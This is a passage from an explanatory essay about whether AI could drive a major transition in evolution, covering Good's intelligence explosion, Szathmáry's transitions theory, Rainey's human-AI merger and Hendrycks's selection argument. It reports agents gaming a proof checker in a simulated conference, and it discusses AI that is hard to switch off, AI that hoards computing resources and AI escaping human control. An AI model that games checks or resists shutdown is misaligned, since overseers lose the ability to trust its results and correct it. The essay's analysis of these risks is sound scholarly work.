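| Cost | Spending on chips and energy can't keep growing | Income from AI and more efficient methods |
| Current methods | Today's kind of neural network can't reach AGI | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
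| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | More and better artificial researchers |
| Abstraction | AI that learns from human concepts may not form new ones | Large groups of AI systems, or learning directly from the world |
| Evaluation | Nobody can quickly and reliably measure general ability above the human level | AI that helps to write and run the tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public anger lead to limits on development | Economic and military competition |

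Evaluation bears directly on Good's loop, because an AI can't improve itself for long if it can't tell a better version from a worse one. In one experiment the report describes, researchers set up a simulated conference where AI agents had to prove harder and harder mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread to others. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. Without a fix, the scores would have kept rising even though the mathematics wasn't improving.

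By late 2026, a deliberate slowdown had also become a realistic possibility. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model and introduced a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, according to *The Wire* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026). OpenAI then joined the call for a slower pace but didn't commit to any specific measures. Fourteen days is a short delay at today's speed, but it would be a long one near the end of the curve for *p* = 2.

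### What speed would add to a handover

An abrupt rise in capability would leave people less time to respond, though it wouldn't by itself put machines in control. In the growth model, going from ten times the human level to a hundred times takes about 137 years with *p* = 0.5 and about eleven months with *p* = 2. A government that needs two years to pass a law could deal with problems as they appeared in the first case, but in the second it would have to pass the law before anyone had seen the problem. Good's condition would also be harder to meet, since people would have to make sure the machine was docile on the first attempt.

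The speed of progress could also determine which successor takes over. If two laboratories follow the curve for *p* = 2 and one is six months behind, its AI is still 91 percent as capable as its rival's after five years, but only 17 percent as capable after 9.9 years. With *p* = 1, it would stay at 95 percent. A small early lead could therefore give one company's machines an overwhelming advantage in an explosion, while slower growth would leave room for many competing systems.

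A handover could be slow even if progress in the laboratories were very fast. Axios points out that companies would have to reorganise their work and workers would have to decide when to trust the new systems. People might also gradually give up control even to AI that had stopped improving, much as Butler's factory owners bought one steam loom after another. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years, even if AI gained no new abilities. A bank that can't afford to have AI check every loan this year might do so in 2032, and by 2040 it might no longer have staff who know how to check loans themselves.

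## Would superhuman AI count as a major transition in evolution?

A major transition in evolution requires new units of selection or a new way of passing on information, so rapid improvement alone would not make AI's arrival one. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out the theory in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), and Szathmáry, who later co-wrote *Evolvable AI*, revised it in 2015. Their criteria do not include greater intelligence. AI already meets some of the criteria and fails others.

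### Seven transitions and what they share

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry wanted to explain why some lineages had become so much more complex, when evolutionary theory doesn't predict that they should. In *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, Szathmáry (2015) takes as the default explanation a random walk that starts near a minimum level of complexity, like Gould's. He thinks the increase may instead have come through a few very large steps, and his revised list of these major transitions has seven.

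| Transition | What came together | What was new about inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | Separate replicating molecules | Genes shared a compartment, and later a chromosome |
| Genetic code | Networks of molecules with partly different codes | Genes became coded instructions for making proteins |
| Eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus | Two kinds of simpler cell | Two sets of genes worked together in one cell |
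| Plastids, the parts of plant cells that capture sunlight | A eukaryotic cell and a cyanobacterium | Genes moved from the cyanobacterium to the cell's nucleus |
| Plants, animals and fungi with many cells | Single cells | Cells passed on which of their genes were active |
| Ant colonies and similar animal societies | Individual animals | Animals used signals and learned from one another |
| Human societies with language | People, including many who were not related | People passed on knowledge in sentences |

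The 1995 list had eight major transitions. Szathmáry later made chromosomes part of the first transition, added plastids and removed sex. Two animals may need each other to reproduce, but a mating pair doesn't produce new mating pairs or become part of anything larger. Depending on a partner is therefore not enough for a major transition.

Three features recur in the list. Units that once reproduced on their own can afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. The parts divide labour, as when an ant queen lays eggs and the workers find food. And information passes to the next generation in a new way. Szathmáry adds that the parts cooperate closely, with little remaining conflict. He doesn't claim that every transition has every feature, or that they all matter equally each time.

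A new kind of inheritance usually starts with *limited heredity*, in which only a few variants can be passed on. It may develop into *unlimited heredity*, in which the possible variants far outnumber all the individuals that will ever live. A stretch of DNA 100 letters long has 4<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>60</sup>, possible sequences, too many for all of them ever to occur.

### How two cells became one

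The eukaryotic cell shows how these features combine. Bacteria and archaea are two groups of single-celled organisms without a nucleus. Around two billion years ago, a bacterium came to live inside an archaeon. Until then, each could live and reproduce without the other.

The partners then divided the work. The bacterium's descendants, the mitochondria, supply energy, and the host supplies proteins they need (Turney, *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, 2018). Some of the mitochondria's genes moved into the host's genome, which made it harder for the partners to separate, and many others disappeared. McShea calls this loss a "complexity drain", in which selection on a whole tends to strip its parts of whatever they no longer need (*Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, 2023).

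A mitochondrion can now reproduce only inside a cell. If it multiplies so fast that it kills the cell, it dies too, so selection on whole cells limits how fast it multiplies.

Szathmáry calls the gap between eukaryotic cells and simpler ones the biggest known discontinuity in evolution. Mitochondria made more energy available for each gene, which let cells evolve many more genes. Biologists still disagree about how the bacterium that became the mitochondrion got into its host, particularly whether the host could already swallow other cells.

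*Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* stresses that after a transition, simpler and more complex forms of life normally coexist, as bacteria and animals do. The history of major transitions therefore doesn't support the prediction that AI will replace humans.

### Why language is on the list

Human groups look much less like single organisms than ant colonies do. People move between groups and have children of their own, whereas most worker ants never reproduce. Szathmáry agrees that human groups are too short-lived to count as a transition in a purely biological sense.

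He includes them because language is a second system of unlimited heredity: a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10<sup>30</sup> strings of ten words, although most of them are nonsense. People can therefore keep adding to what earlier generations knew. Unlike ants, they can also use language to negotiate who does what, even with strangers.

Szathmáry favours a theory in which language began with *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species that took carcasses from dangerous predators. Nobody could do this alone, so cooperation and a simple form of language would have developed together. Medicine and farming have since weakened natural selection on human bodies, and he concludes that "it is culture where the main action is going on."

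### Does the list belong together?

A list of great events that ends with humans deserves some suspicion. McShea and Simpson (2011), in *The miscellaneous transitions in evolution*, begin with Mark Twain's joke that if the Eiffel Tower stood for the history of the world and the paint on its top knob for the human part, anybody would see that the tower was built for the paint. They ask what property, if any, really increases along the path that leads to people, and they call such a property "theoretical unity".

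Critics say the list of major transitions lacks this unity. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a paper with the same title as the 1995 book, the philosopher Okasha reports McShea and Simpson's worry that the term could come to cover any event an author thinks important. He would keep only the events in which free-living units formed a larger one, which excludes language, sex, the genetic code and the change from RNA to DNA as the store of genes. *What are the major transitions?* (Herron 2020) similarly proposes counting all and only the events that produce a new level of selection.

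Szathmáry calls the double definition "a feature rather than a bug". According to Okasha, Szathmáry reasons that a new unit often needs a new kind of inheritance before it can develop fully. For example, a body needs its liver cells to produce more liver cells when they divide, even though all its cells have much the same genes.

The narrow definition makes it easier to look for one theory that explains every transition, but leaving language off the list doesn't change how much it affected life on Earth. The choice of definition matters more for AI, because the best evidence that AI is a transition concerns information, the part of the definition that Okasha and Herron would drop.

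### Digital information as a transition

In *Information in the Biosphere* (2016), written before today's AI models existed, Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp argued that people were already in the middle of a major transition that was merging biology, technology and society. They based their argument on information, and their estimates, most of them for about 2014, compare digital storage with DNA.

| Store of information | Size in bytes |
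|---|---|
| One copy of the genome of each of the 7.2 billion people then alive | 1 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| All digital storage | 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| All the DNA in all the cells on Earth | 1.3 × 10<sup>37</sup> |

Digital storage therefore held about 500 times as much information as the human genomes. It had doubled roughly every two and a half years for three decades, and Gillings and colleagues calculated that it would match all the DNA on Earth in about 110 years.

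That date assumes growth of 38 percent a year, the top of their range. At 30 percent, the bottom, digital information would take about 135 years to match the information in DNA. Either rate would have to hold for more than a century. Their abstract says that digital information had already reached "a similar magnitude" to the information in the biosphere, but by their own figures DNA held more than two quadrillion times as much.

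The totals also count every copy, so neither measures how much distinct information there is. Nearly all the cells in a person's body carry almost the same genome, and a popular video may be stored on thousands of servers.

Gillings and colleagues have better arguments than the totals. Digital copying can be far more accurate than DNA copying, whose error rate they put at between one in a hundred million and one in ten billion. Digital files vary, and they multiply at different rates because people share some videos millions of times and ignore others. People usually make changes on purpose, as when they edit Wikipedia, so improvements needn't depend on chance. Software can combine material from anywhere in the world, whereas most animals can combine genes only with their own species. Digital information also affects the world directly when algorithms trade shares or suggest whom to date.

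"Information in the Biosphere: Biological and Digital Worlds" suggests that biological and digital information could either compete through natural selection or join in a "superorganism" whose parts divide the work with little conflict.

These arguments make a much stronger case for a new form of inheritance than for a new kind of individual. A widely shared video is not part of a larger organism, and neither was a popular song in 1900. Much of digital culture could also be the old transition continuing in a new medium, because an e-book passes on the same sentences as a printed book. AI is a stronger example of new inheritance, because a copy of a trained program can do what the original was trained to do without being trained again.

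### AI against the criteria

The table shows how well AI met the criteria in late 2026, with AI systems as the possible parts and teams of them as the possible whole.

| Criterion | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Formerly independent units reproduce only as parts of a whole | Not met | Agents work in teams, but developers can still copy or replace each one separately |
| Selection acts on the whole | Partly met | Developers copy team set-ups that work well, but also go on choosing among individual models |
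| The parts divide labour | Partly met | One agent may write code while another checks it, but they can often swap jobs |
| The parts cooperate with little conflict | Partly met | Agents can pursue a shared goal, but in the simulated mathematics conference some cheated and others tried to report them |
| Information passes on in a new way | Met | A copy of a model has the skills that the original learned |
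| Heredity is unlimited | Met | A model has far more possible settings than there could ever be models |

The last row is true even of small models. The number of possible versions of a model with a billion adjustable numbers, each with 256 possible values, is about 2.4 billion digits long. Nearly all of these versions would be useless, as are nearly all random strings of DNA.

The division of labour is weaker than it looks. McShea doubts that human societies are a major transition partly because people can change jobs, whereas the parts of a highly integrated organism, such as nerve cells, specialise for good. An AI model can change from programmer to reviewer as soon as it gets a new instruction.

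McShea also argues that a society must be a distinct thing before selection can turn it into an individual. People belong to overlapping families, workplaces and tennis clubs, which blurs the boundaries of each. AI teams overlap even more, since copies of one model may work for thousands of rival companies on the same day.

Szathmáry's test for whether a population is on its way to a major transition has three conditions: units that used to reproduce independently must join, they must do something useful together, and something about their inheritance must be new. The eukaryotic cell, for example, began with two organisms that had each survived without the other. AI teams meet the second and third conditions, but most AI systems don't meet the first. They have never reproduced independently, because people built them as tools and made the copies.

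In his Open Forum article *The evolution of AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks also concludes that AI doesn't yet qualify as a major transition. He accepts that AI already meets the conditions for evolution. He also sees trends that resemble past transitions: AI systems are growing more complex, new training methods reorganise how they handle information, and teams of agents make it harder to say what a single AI is. But similar changes happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so he doesn't count these trends as evidence of a major transition.

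Brooks says two developments would change his mind. One is a close partnership in which humans and machines evolve together into a new kind of individual, which Rainey explores in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*. The other is an entirely new realm of intelligent life. Szathmáry warned of something similar in a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, describing a new major transition in which evolvable AI would replace or at least dominate humans.

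A new realm of life would count as a major transition for Brooks, but it might not for Okasha or Herron. If machines began to build and improve copies of themselves without human help, they would be a new lineage with a new kind of inheritance. Under the narrow definition, even machines that took over the planet would not be a major transition unless they also formed a new level of selection by joining into larger units that reproduced as wholes.

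### Intelligence is not a criterion

A crossover could therefore happen without a transition. Suppose a company builds one system that outperforms every human expert, keeps it on its own computers and designs each new version from scratch. No independent units would have joined, and no version would inherit anything from the last. If the company copied the system instead, the copies would inherit its skills, but the same is true of systems that aren't superhuman. In the 1990s, banks used small neural networks to read cheques, and engineers could copy those just as exactly.

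A major transition could also happen without AI surpassing human intelligence. For example, one kind of computer virus might be good at breaking into machines and another at hiding there. If they came to depend on each other so much that neither could spread alone, and selection began to act on the pair, they would meet the narrow definition even if neither was as intelligent as a mouse.

Past transitions in evolution didn't require much intelligence. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* points out that ordinary advantages such as efficiency and stability can drive them. For example, genes may have joined into chromosomes because linked genes were copied together and reached the same offspring. The larger effect came later, when organisms with chromosomes could evolve in ways that separate genes could not. The importance of a transition may therefore not be apparent when it happens, whereas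 AI surpassing human intelligence would matter immediately to anyone whose job a machine could do better.

### The view from the planet

The astrobiologist Sara Walker reaches a different answer by treating the transition as a change in the whole planet. In *From Biosphere To Technosphere*, Gardels quotes her describing thinking technologies as "the next major transition in the planetary evolution of life on Earth". She sees cells, animals, societies and AI as parts of one lineage of information that goes back to the origin of life. On this view, a telescope is a later form of the vision that animals evolved. Walker thinks technology is itself life, so she denies that it is replacing life.

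Walker's view makes it easy, perhaps too easy, for AI to count as a transition, because nearly everything people make, including spoons, descends from earlier life in her sense. Her view explains why AI belongs in the history of life, but it needs a further test to identify which inventions are major transitions.

Walker, the astrophysicist Adam Frank and a colleague have proposed something closer to a test. They define *planetary intelligence* as collective knowledge that operates at the scale of a planet and forms part of how its air, water, land and life work together. They divide a planet's history into four stages:

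1. *Immature biosphere.* Life exists but has little effect on the planet as a whole.
2. *Mature biosphere.* Life strongly affects the air and climate, and may help to keep them stable.
3. *Immature technosphere.* Technology changes the planet without anyone steering the overall effect.
4. *Mature technosphere.* A civilisation deliberately manages its effects so that it and the rest of life can last.

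They place the Earth today in the third stage. They think such a planet has less planetary intelligence than one with a mature biosphere and no technology, because its technology undermines the conditions it depends on. They give the international response to ozone damage as one early example of something better. They mention AI only as something that might help people act on knowledge of such damage.

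These stages are not major transitions in Szathmáry's sense. The Earth has no offspring, so natural selection can't favour well-managed planets over badly managed ones the way it favours some cells over others. The stages still set a standard that superhuman AI could fail to meet. AI could move the Earth towards the fourth stage by helping people to stabilise the climate. But whatever AI achieved in mathematics, the Earth would remain in the third stage if AI's main effect were to add gas-burning data centres.

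## Could humans and AI merge into one evolutionary individual?

Humans could be part of a major transition involving AI. The bacterium and the archaeon that formed the first eukaryotic cell both still have descendants inside our cells, and humans and AI might likewise become parts of something that reproduces as a whole. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has described in detail how this could happen. His proposal requires only that children inherit AI from their parents. Unlike Kurzweil's merger, it needs no brain implants, and the AI doesn't have to be smarter than people.

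### Inheriting a parent's AI

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey starts from the fact that humans meet the conditions for natural selection and personal AI does not. The AI on one phone comes to differ from the AI on another because each learns from its user, but neither has offspring. Rainey imagines a rule that would give them some:

1. Everyone must have a personal AI device, which goes on learning from its owner.
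2. When the owner has a child, the child gets a new device, and someone copies onto it what the parent's AI has learned.
3. The pairs of person and AI differ in how well they serve reproduction. Phones already affect people's health, travel and choice of partner, so an AI could affect how many children its owner has.
4. Pairs with more children leave more copies of both the parent's genes and the parent's AI. Selection then acts on the pair.

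Suppose one woman's AI persuades her to see a doctor early when she is ill, while another woman's AI keeps her up all night watching videos. If the first woman has three children, the second has one, and each child gets a copy of its mother's AI, the next generation will have three copies of the first AI and one of the second, without anyone having to decide which AI is better.

At first, the AI depends completely on its owner, but the owner could manage without it. Rainey expects selection to make the dependence mutual, because people who work well with an inherited AI would have more children even if they coped badly without it. Eventually, families might keep copying their AI without any rule requiring it.

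People have also long handed down hammers without merging with them. Rainey replies that a hammer can't learn from its owner or respond to what the owner does. That difference is a good reason to expect people and AI to adapt to each other faster, but any object that affected how many children people had would be inherited in the same way.

Rainey thinks it would probably work best for children to inherit their AI from one parent, as they do with mitochondria. If children inherited mitochondria from both parents, the two sets could compete inside the child and harm it. But when only mothers pass on mitochondria, selection does little to remove mitochondrial mutations that harm only males. Similarly, an AI inherited only from mothers could become bad at helping sons and still spread just as well.

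### Reeds, bacteria and laws

The copying rule is meant to solve a circular problem. Natural selection can make groups better at reproducing, but it can't act on groups until they reproduce. Rainey's solution is *ecological scaffolding*, in which something outside the groups makes them vary, reproduce and pass on traits before they can do so themselves. In *Individuality Through Ecology*, Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues (2024) call the later stage *endogenization*, when the groups develop properties that make the scaffold unnecessary.

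Rainey's first example is a pond where microbes need oxygen from the surface, where they can grow only by clinging to a reed. One cell settles on each reed, and its descendants form a mat. When a mat grows too heavy and dies, a cell from another mat colonises the empty reed. The new mat resembles the one its founder came from, so mats have offspring, even though the cells have no built-in ability to form a larger organism. Cells that grow slowly but make a lot of glue may now do best, because their mats last longer.

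His second example is an experiment with two strains of bacteria that differ only in colour, one glowing green and the other red. The researchers put equal mixtures, which look yellow, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded the 30 communities that were furthest from yellow and started two new ones from each of the rest. After 35 rounds there were still yellow communities. When the researchers chose the survivors at random instead, the green strain grew faster and took over every well.

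So selection on whole groups can overcome competition within them, at least while someone keeps discarding the groups that fail. The experiment didn't show that the bacteria could stay balanced on their own once this stopped, although Rainey expects further selection to lead to that and cites models in which it does.

In *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues (2024) examined whether traits that evolve under an ecological scaffold last after it is removed. In their model, cells either divide or leave for a new patch of food. When each cell had a fixed tendency to leave, selection changed that tendency as soon as the scaffold was removed, so the scaffold's effects didn't last. They could last if cells responded to how many others were nearby. In general, the new way of life has to be stable under ordinary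 conditions, even though it couldn't have evolved under them, and the scaffold has to remain long enough for the population to reach it.

In Rainey's proposal, the scaffold is a law. Suppose a government repeals it after two hundred years. If families that stop copying their AI do just as well as the others, the union of humans and AI will probably end. It is more likely to last if children without an inherited AI can no longer find work or a partner.

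Whoever controls the law would also greatly influence what evolves. In an essay for the magazine *Max Planck Research*, Rainey (2023) warns that political parties or religious groups could require their followers to use only AI trained to support their goals.

### The first complex cells as a model

Rainey and fellow biologist Michael Hochberg developed the comparison with the eukaryotic cell in a September 2025 opinion piece in the journal PNAS. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reproduces its opening paragraphs. Unlike the family device, the AI they describe is a single system embedded in societies around the world, where it advises people and mediates between them. It doesn't reproduce, but it probably changes its own code in response to events.

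Rainey and Hochberg think the two microbes that merged to form the eukaryotic cell probably began with a loose and possibly hostile relationship, which deepened until each depended on the other. Human dependence on AI could deepen in the same way without anyone deciding to merge. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they see early signs in AI's influence on people's choice of partner, careers and access to education, and in people training AI that then shapes their behaviour. If humans and AI did merge, humans could supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) describes humans in this future as possible subcomponents of an entity that AI coordinates.

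The early signs are good evidence that dependence is growing, but dependence alone isn't enough for a transition to one evolutionary individual. A farming family and its maize, for example, depend on each other but reproduce separately.

A single worldwide system raises another problem, because selection needs a population whose members differ. On Bownds's reading of the argument, different cultures would adopt different AI, and the resulting hybrids would compete. But Rainey himself argued in 2023 that one society replacing another is like grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain. The winner spreads, but societies don't produce offspring societies the way beehives produce new hives.

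### Parts that come from inside

Rainey and Hochberg concede that the comparison with the cell is imperfect, because AI didn't begin as an independent lineage. In his 2026 paper on autogenic transitions, Rainey argues that this doesn't necessarily rule out a transition, because a lineage can produce a new part from within and then start to inherit it.

Biology has some partial precedents. Peroxisomes, small compartments that help cells with their chemistry, have no DNA of their own. A cell builds them from its own proteins and passes them on when it divides, as Rainey notes in an earlier draft of the paper. But peroxisomes have never had evolutionary interests of their own. Transmissible cancers do have such interests. The facial tumours of Tasmanian devils began as the cells of one animal and now spread between animals as a separate, evolving lineage. They live as parasites and have never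 become a useful part of a devil.

Rainey distinguishes three relations between humans and AI:

| Relation | How the AI continues | Could human–AI pairs evolve as lineages? |
|---|---|---|
| AI as infrastructure | Its makers retrain and update it | No, though it can affect which people have more children |
| AI as a separate lineage | It copies itself with variation and forms partnerships with humans | Yes, if the partnerships become reliable |
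| AI as an inherited part of human development | Parents pass it to their children under a stable rule | Yes |

He puts today's large language models in the first row. They keep improvements from one version to the next, but using them doesn't produce new human-AI pairs. The third row is his clearest candidate for a transition that starts from within. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that the paper doesn't predict that a transition will happen.

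### Do families pass on AI?

Rainey points out that parents already give their children old phones, apps and subscriptions. This is a weak form of inheritance, because Bourrat and colleagues define heritability as how much more offspring resemble their parents than they resemble the rest of the population. Two neighbours who use the same chatbot have the same underlying model, whoever their parents are. A family could pass on mostly saved conversations and settings, though teenagers tend to prefer their own.

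Rainey makes a similar point about the microbes that live in and on people. If babies got all their microbes from their mothers and never exchanged any later, humans and their microbes would evolve together as units. Aphids and the bacteria inside their cells come close to this. But people pick up microbes from others throughout their lives, much as they pick up software.

Even under a strict copying rule, inheritance could fade quickly. Suppose that each year new experience replaces a tenth of what an AI has learned. A child who receives a copy at birth and becomes a parent at 25 will have only about 7 percent of the grandparent's contribution left to pass on.

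Companies can also update every copy of an AI at once. In his magazine essay, Rainey says the device and the operating system can change rapidly as long as the AI's learned state passes to the child. This would work if updates left that state intact, but a new model might use the same memories very differently, which could erase differences between families that had built up over a century. By contrast, nobody can replace the mitochondria in every living person at once. The company would also be choosing what spreads, as a breeder does, and would probably favor what sells over what helps its customers raise children.

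This problem may already exist in a milder form. *Cognition spaces* (2026) suggests that pairs of humans and AI could become a new unit of selection, but it also cites evidence that language is becoming more uniform as AI spreads. If AI makes people more alike, selection will have fewer differences between pairs to act on.

AI also changes much faster than human populations evolve. Suppose a tenth of the population has a kind of AI that gives its owners 10 percent more children than everyone else. If children always inherited their parents' kind of AI, it would reach half the population after about 23 generations, or nearly 600 years. Few laws have lasted that long, and AI companies replace their models within months or a few years.

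Partners with very different generation times can still evolve together. Bacteria go through many generations within one animal's life. In the model in *Darwinian selection of host and bacteria supports emergence of Lamarckian-like adaptation*, this lets them adapt to a poison during a parent's life and make the offspring more tolerant of it. An inherited AI could similarly pass on what it had learned about managing a parent's asthma. *Within-host microbial selection and multiple microbial generations* models a conflict between the partners' interests. Close inheritance from parent to offspring favoured the microbes, while looser inheritance favoured the hosts, although the conflict was smallest when the microbes had many generations in each host's lifetime.

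The most serious difficulty is that AI can spread without being passed from parent to child. A program that strangers can download could reach a million people in a week, so its success would have little to do with how many children its users had. Selection would favour AI that people like to share, even if it made them worse parents. Rainey's law would therefore have to both make parents copy their AI for their children and stop everyone else from copying it.

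### Companies instead of families

Companies could avoid some of these problems. Rainey notes that businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce, partly because much of a company's knowledge is in its employees' heads. If an AI held the company's routines, training methods and ways of making decisions, the owners could copy the AI to another city, hire new people and have a second company much like the first. The market would then favour companies that were good at reproducing this way.

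Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, develops this idea and concludes from preliminary results that such businesses could cause a transition even if nobody intended one. The work is theoretical and has no data yet from companies that reproduce this way. It does address the difference in speed, since a company could produce offspring within months.

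The humans fit less well into this scheme. An employee can resign, work for a competitor and have children who never work for the company. The new branch inherits its AI from the parent company but recruits its people from outside. If the companies did evolve as units, people might be more like part of their environment than an inherited part. Rainey expects such companies to hire and keep people who comply with the AI's routines, which could change working life a great deal without merging humans and AI into one organism.

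### One individual need not be one mind

None of this would necessarily give humans and AI a shared mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, separates two easily confused questions, whether a pair reproduces as a unit and whether it thinks as one. An oak tree is an evolutionary individual but has no mind. A person whose brain was linked to computers, as Kurzweil imagines, might share one mind with them, but the person and the computers would not be an evolutionary individual if every child were born without the link.

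Shi describes five levels of integration. At the first, people use AI as a tool for a particular task. At the second, which is common today, AI organises information, but people still set the goals and judge the results. The third level involves stable routines in which each side regularly responds to the other, and the fourth involves shared records that make each side's future behaviour depend on their history together. At the fifth, the person and the AI would jointly maintain and revise memories of events and use them in many kinds of thinking. Shi says nobody has established that any pair has reached this level.

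The evidence that an AI had become part of a person's mind would be stronger if the person's recollections changed the AI's record and that record changed how the person later remembered and reasoned. The person would also need to be able to correct mistakes. Heavy use alone is not enough. A driver may be lost without a navigation system, but the system is still outside the driver's mind.

Humans could therefore become part of a new evolutionary individual and notice little difference in their own thinking. They might still disagree with their AI often, as long as the disagreements didn't stop them from having children and passing the AI on to them.

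### What mitochondria kept and lost

Mitochondria show what can happen when one organism becomes part of another. By one measure they have done very well, since they live in the cells of nearly all plants, animals and fungi. They still divide, but human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes, whereas many free-living bacteria have thousands. The host gave rise to the nucleus, which controls most of what the cell does.

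Rainey fears that humans would end up in the position of the mitochondria. Under evolutionary theory, the lineage that starts a transition won't necessarily be in charge afterwards, and he argues that having invented AI would give people "no protection". They would keep their bodies and go on having children, and there might be more of them than ever. But they could lose the ability to live without AI and the freedom to decide when, and with whom, to have children. They could also lose skills much faster than mitochondria lost genes, because a skill can disappear once one generation stops teaching it.

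The comparison may be too gloomy in one respect. The nucleus contains the instructions for building nearly all of the cell, including most of the proteins in its mitochondria. In a union with AI, human DNA would still contain those instructions, so humans look more like the nucleus. But an AI that chose people's partners or selected their embryos could control which human genes were passed on without containing any of them.

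In the statement from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, Hochberg calls this loss of autonomy "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. Rainey thinks people today would be horrified by it, though he suspects that humans in the union would be barely aware of what their ancestors had given up.

The stability Hochberg mentions is that of the whole, and it often depends on controlling the parts. When a cell in the human body starts dividing at the body's expense, the result can be cancer, and the body has evolved ways to stop or kill such cells. A person who wanted to have children without passing on the family's AI would threaten the union in a similar way, and selection would favour unions that could prevent people from doing so.

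## Would natural selection favour AI over humans?

Even if humans and AI never merged, selection could act on AI alone. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition among companies and among militaries was already selecting AI systems and would tend to favour selfish ones. Philosophers and evolutionary biologists have since debated this, and much of their disagreement is about who decides which AI systems get copied.

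### Competition as a selector

Hendrycks begins with Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. AI systems vary because many companies build them and customers adapt them to different jobs. New systems resemble old ones because developers reuse code and training data and imitate their rivals. Some systems also spread much further than others. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), reject his conclusion but praise him for using a rigorous definition.

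Hendrycks argues that selection usually rewards selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads an individual's own information at the expense of others, whether or not this is intended. Suppose one company tells its AI sales agents never to break the law, while another tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options and will sometimes make a sale that the first company's agents have to pass up. Customers who compare the agents only by sales figures will buy more of the second kind. Similarly, an AI that a firm can't switch off without stopping its payroll will probably outlast one that is easy to remove.

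Animals evolve to help each other mostly when they are related or when the favour is likely to be returned. Hendrycks doubts that this would protect humans from AI that surpassed them in every cognitive ability, because such AI would not be related to humans and would gain little from their favours. The textbook section *Evolutionary Pressures*, from AI Safety Book, likewise predicts selfish systems "by default".

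Selection among AI systems changes which traits are common in them, but this does not by itself mean that selection favours AI over humans. Humans are not a variety of AI, so competition between the two would be more like that between goats and tortoises on an island, where the goats eat the plants that the tortoises need. Selection among AI systems would threaten people only if it produced AI that took or damaged something people depend on.

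### The Price equation

In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. It contains nothing specific to genes, so it applies to computer programs too:

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Here *z* is how much of the trait an individual has, *w* is its number of offspring, and a bar means the average over the population. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring, and negative if they leave fewer. In the last term, Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between offspring and parent, and E means the average. A trait therefore spreads if its bearers leave more offspring than others, unless the offspring tend to lose it.

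Suppose half the copies of an AI program keep hold of computing resources after they finish a job. These copies have *z* = 1 and leave 1.2 offspring on average, while the others have *z* = 0 and leave 1.0. If offspring always inherit the trait, the last term is zero. The average number of offspring is 1.1, and the covariance is

(0.5 × 1.2) − (1.1 × 0.5) = 0.05

Dividing 0.05 by 1.1 gives about 0.045, so the trait rises from 50 percent to 54.5 percent in one generation. After ten generations it reaches 86 percent.

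If the people who run the program dislike the trait and delete enough of its bearers to cut their average offspring to 0.8, the covariance becomes −0.05 and the overall average number of offspring becomes 0.9. The trait's share falls to 44.4 percent after one generation and to about 10 percent after ten. The program has not changed, so the result depends on who sets the number of offspring.

Developers can also make the trait less common through the last term. Suppose bearers of the trait again leave 1.2 offspring, but developers retrain a tenth of these offspring to give the resources back. The last term is then 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1) = −0.06, which outweighs the covariance of 0.05, and the trait falls to 49.1 percent. Dog breeders can't do this by training, because puppies don't inherit what their parents have learned.

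*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that humans will control AI reproduction at first, because they will decide which systems get computing resources and therefore which lineages grow.

### Domesticated and feral AI

Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions cover every kind of selection, including a farmer's choice of which cows to breed. But the evidence that selection produces selfish creatures comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses the winners. Dogs meet all three conditions, and many breeds have become meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

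Boudry and Friederich call a population *domesticated* if humans control its reproduction and *feral* if it has escaped that control. Most house cats are only partly domesticated, because they choose their own mates. By this standard AI is domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich also expect developers to weed out systems that seem deceitful or hungry for power, which would select against those traits.

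AI also changes differently from most living things. Engineers make large changes on purpose and borrow ideas from other companies, so AI lineages are more tangled than family trees. These differences make biology a less reliable guide to what AI will become, but they don't show that it will be harmless. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe. An army could breed AI to be as lethal as possible, much as some people have bred dogs to fight.

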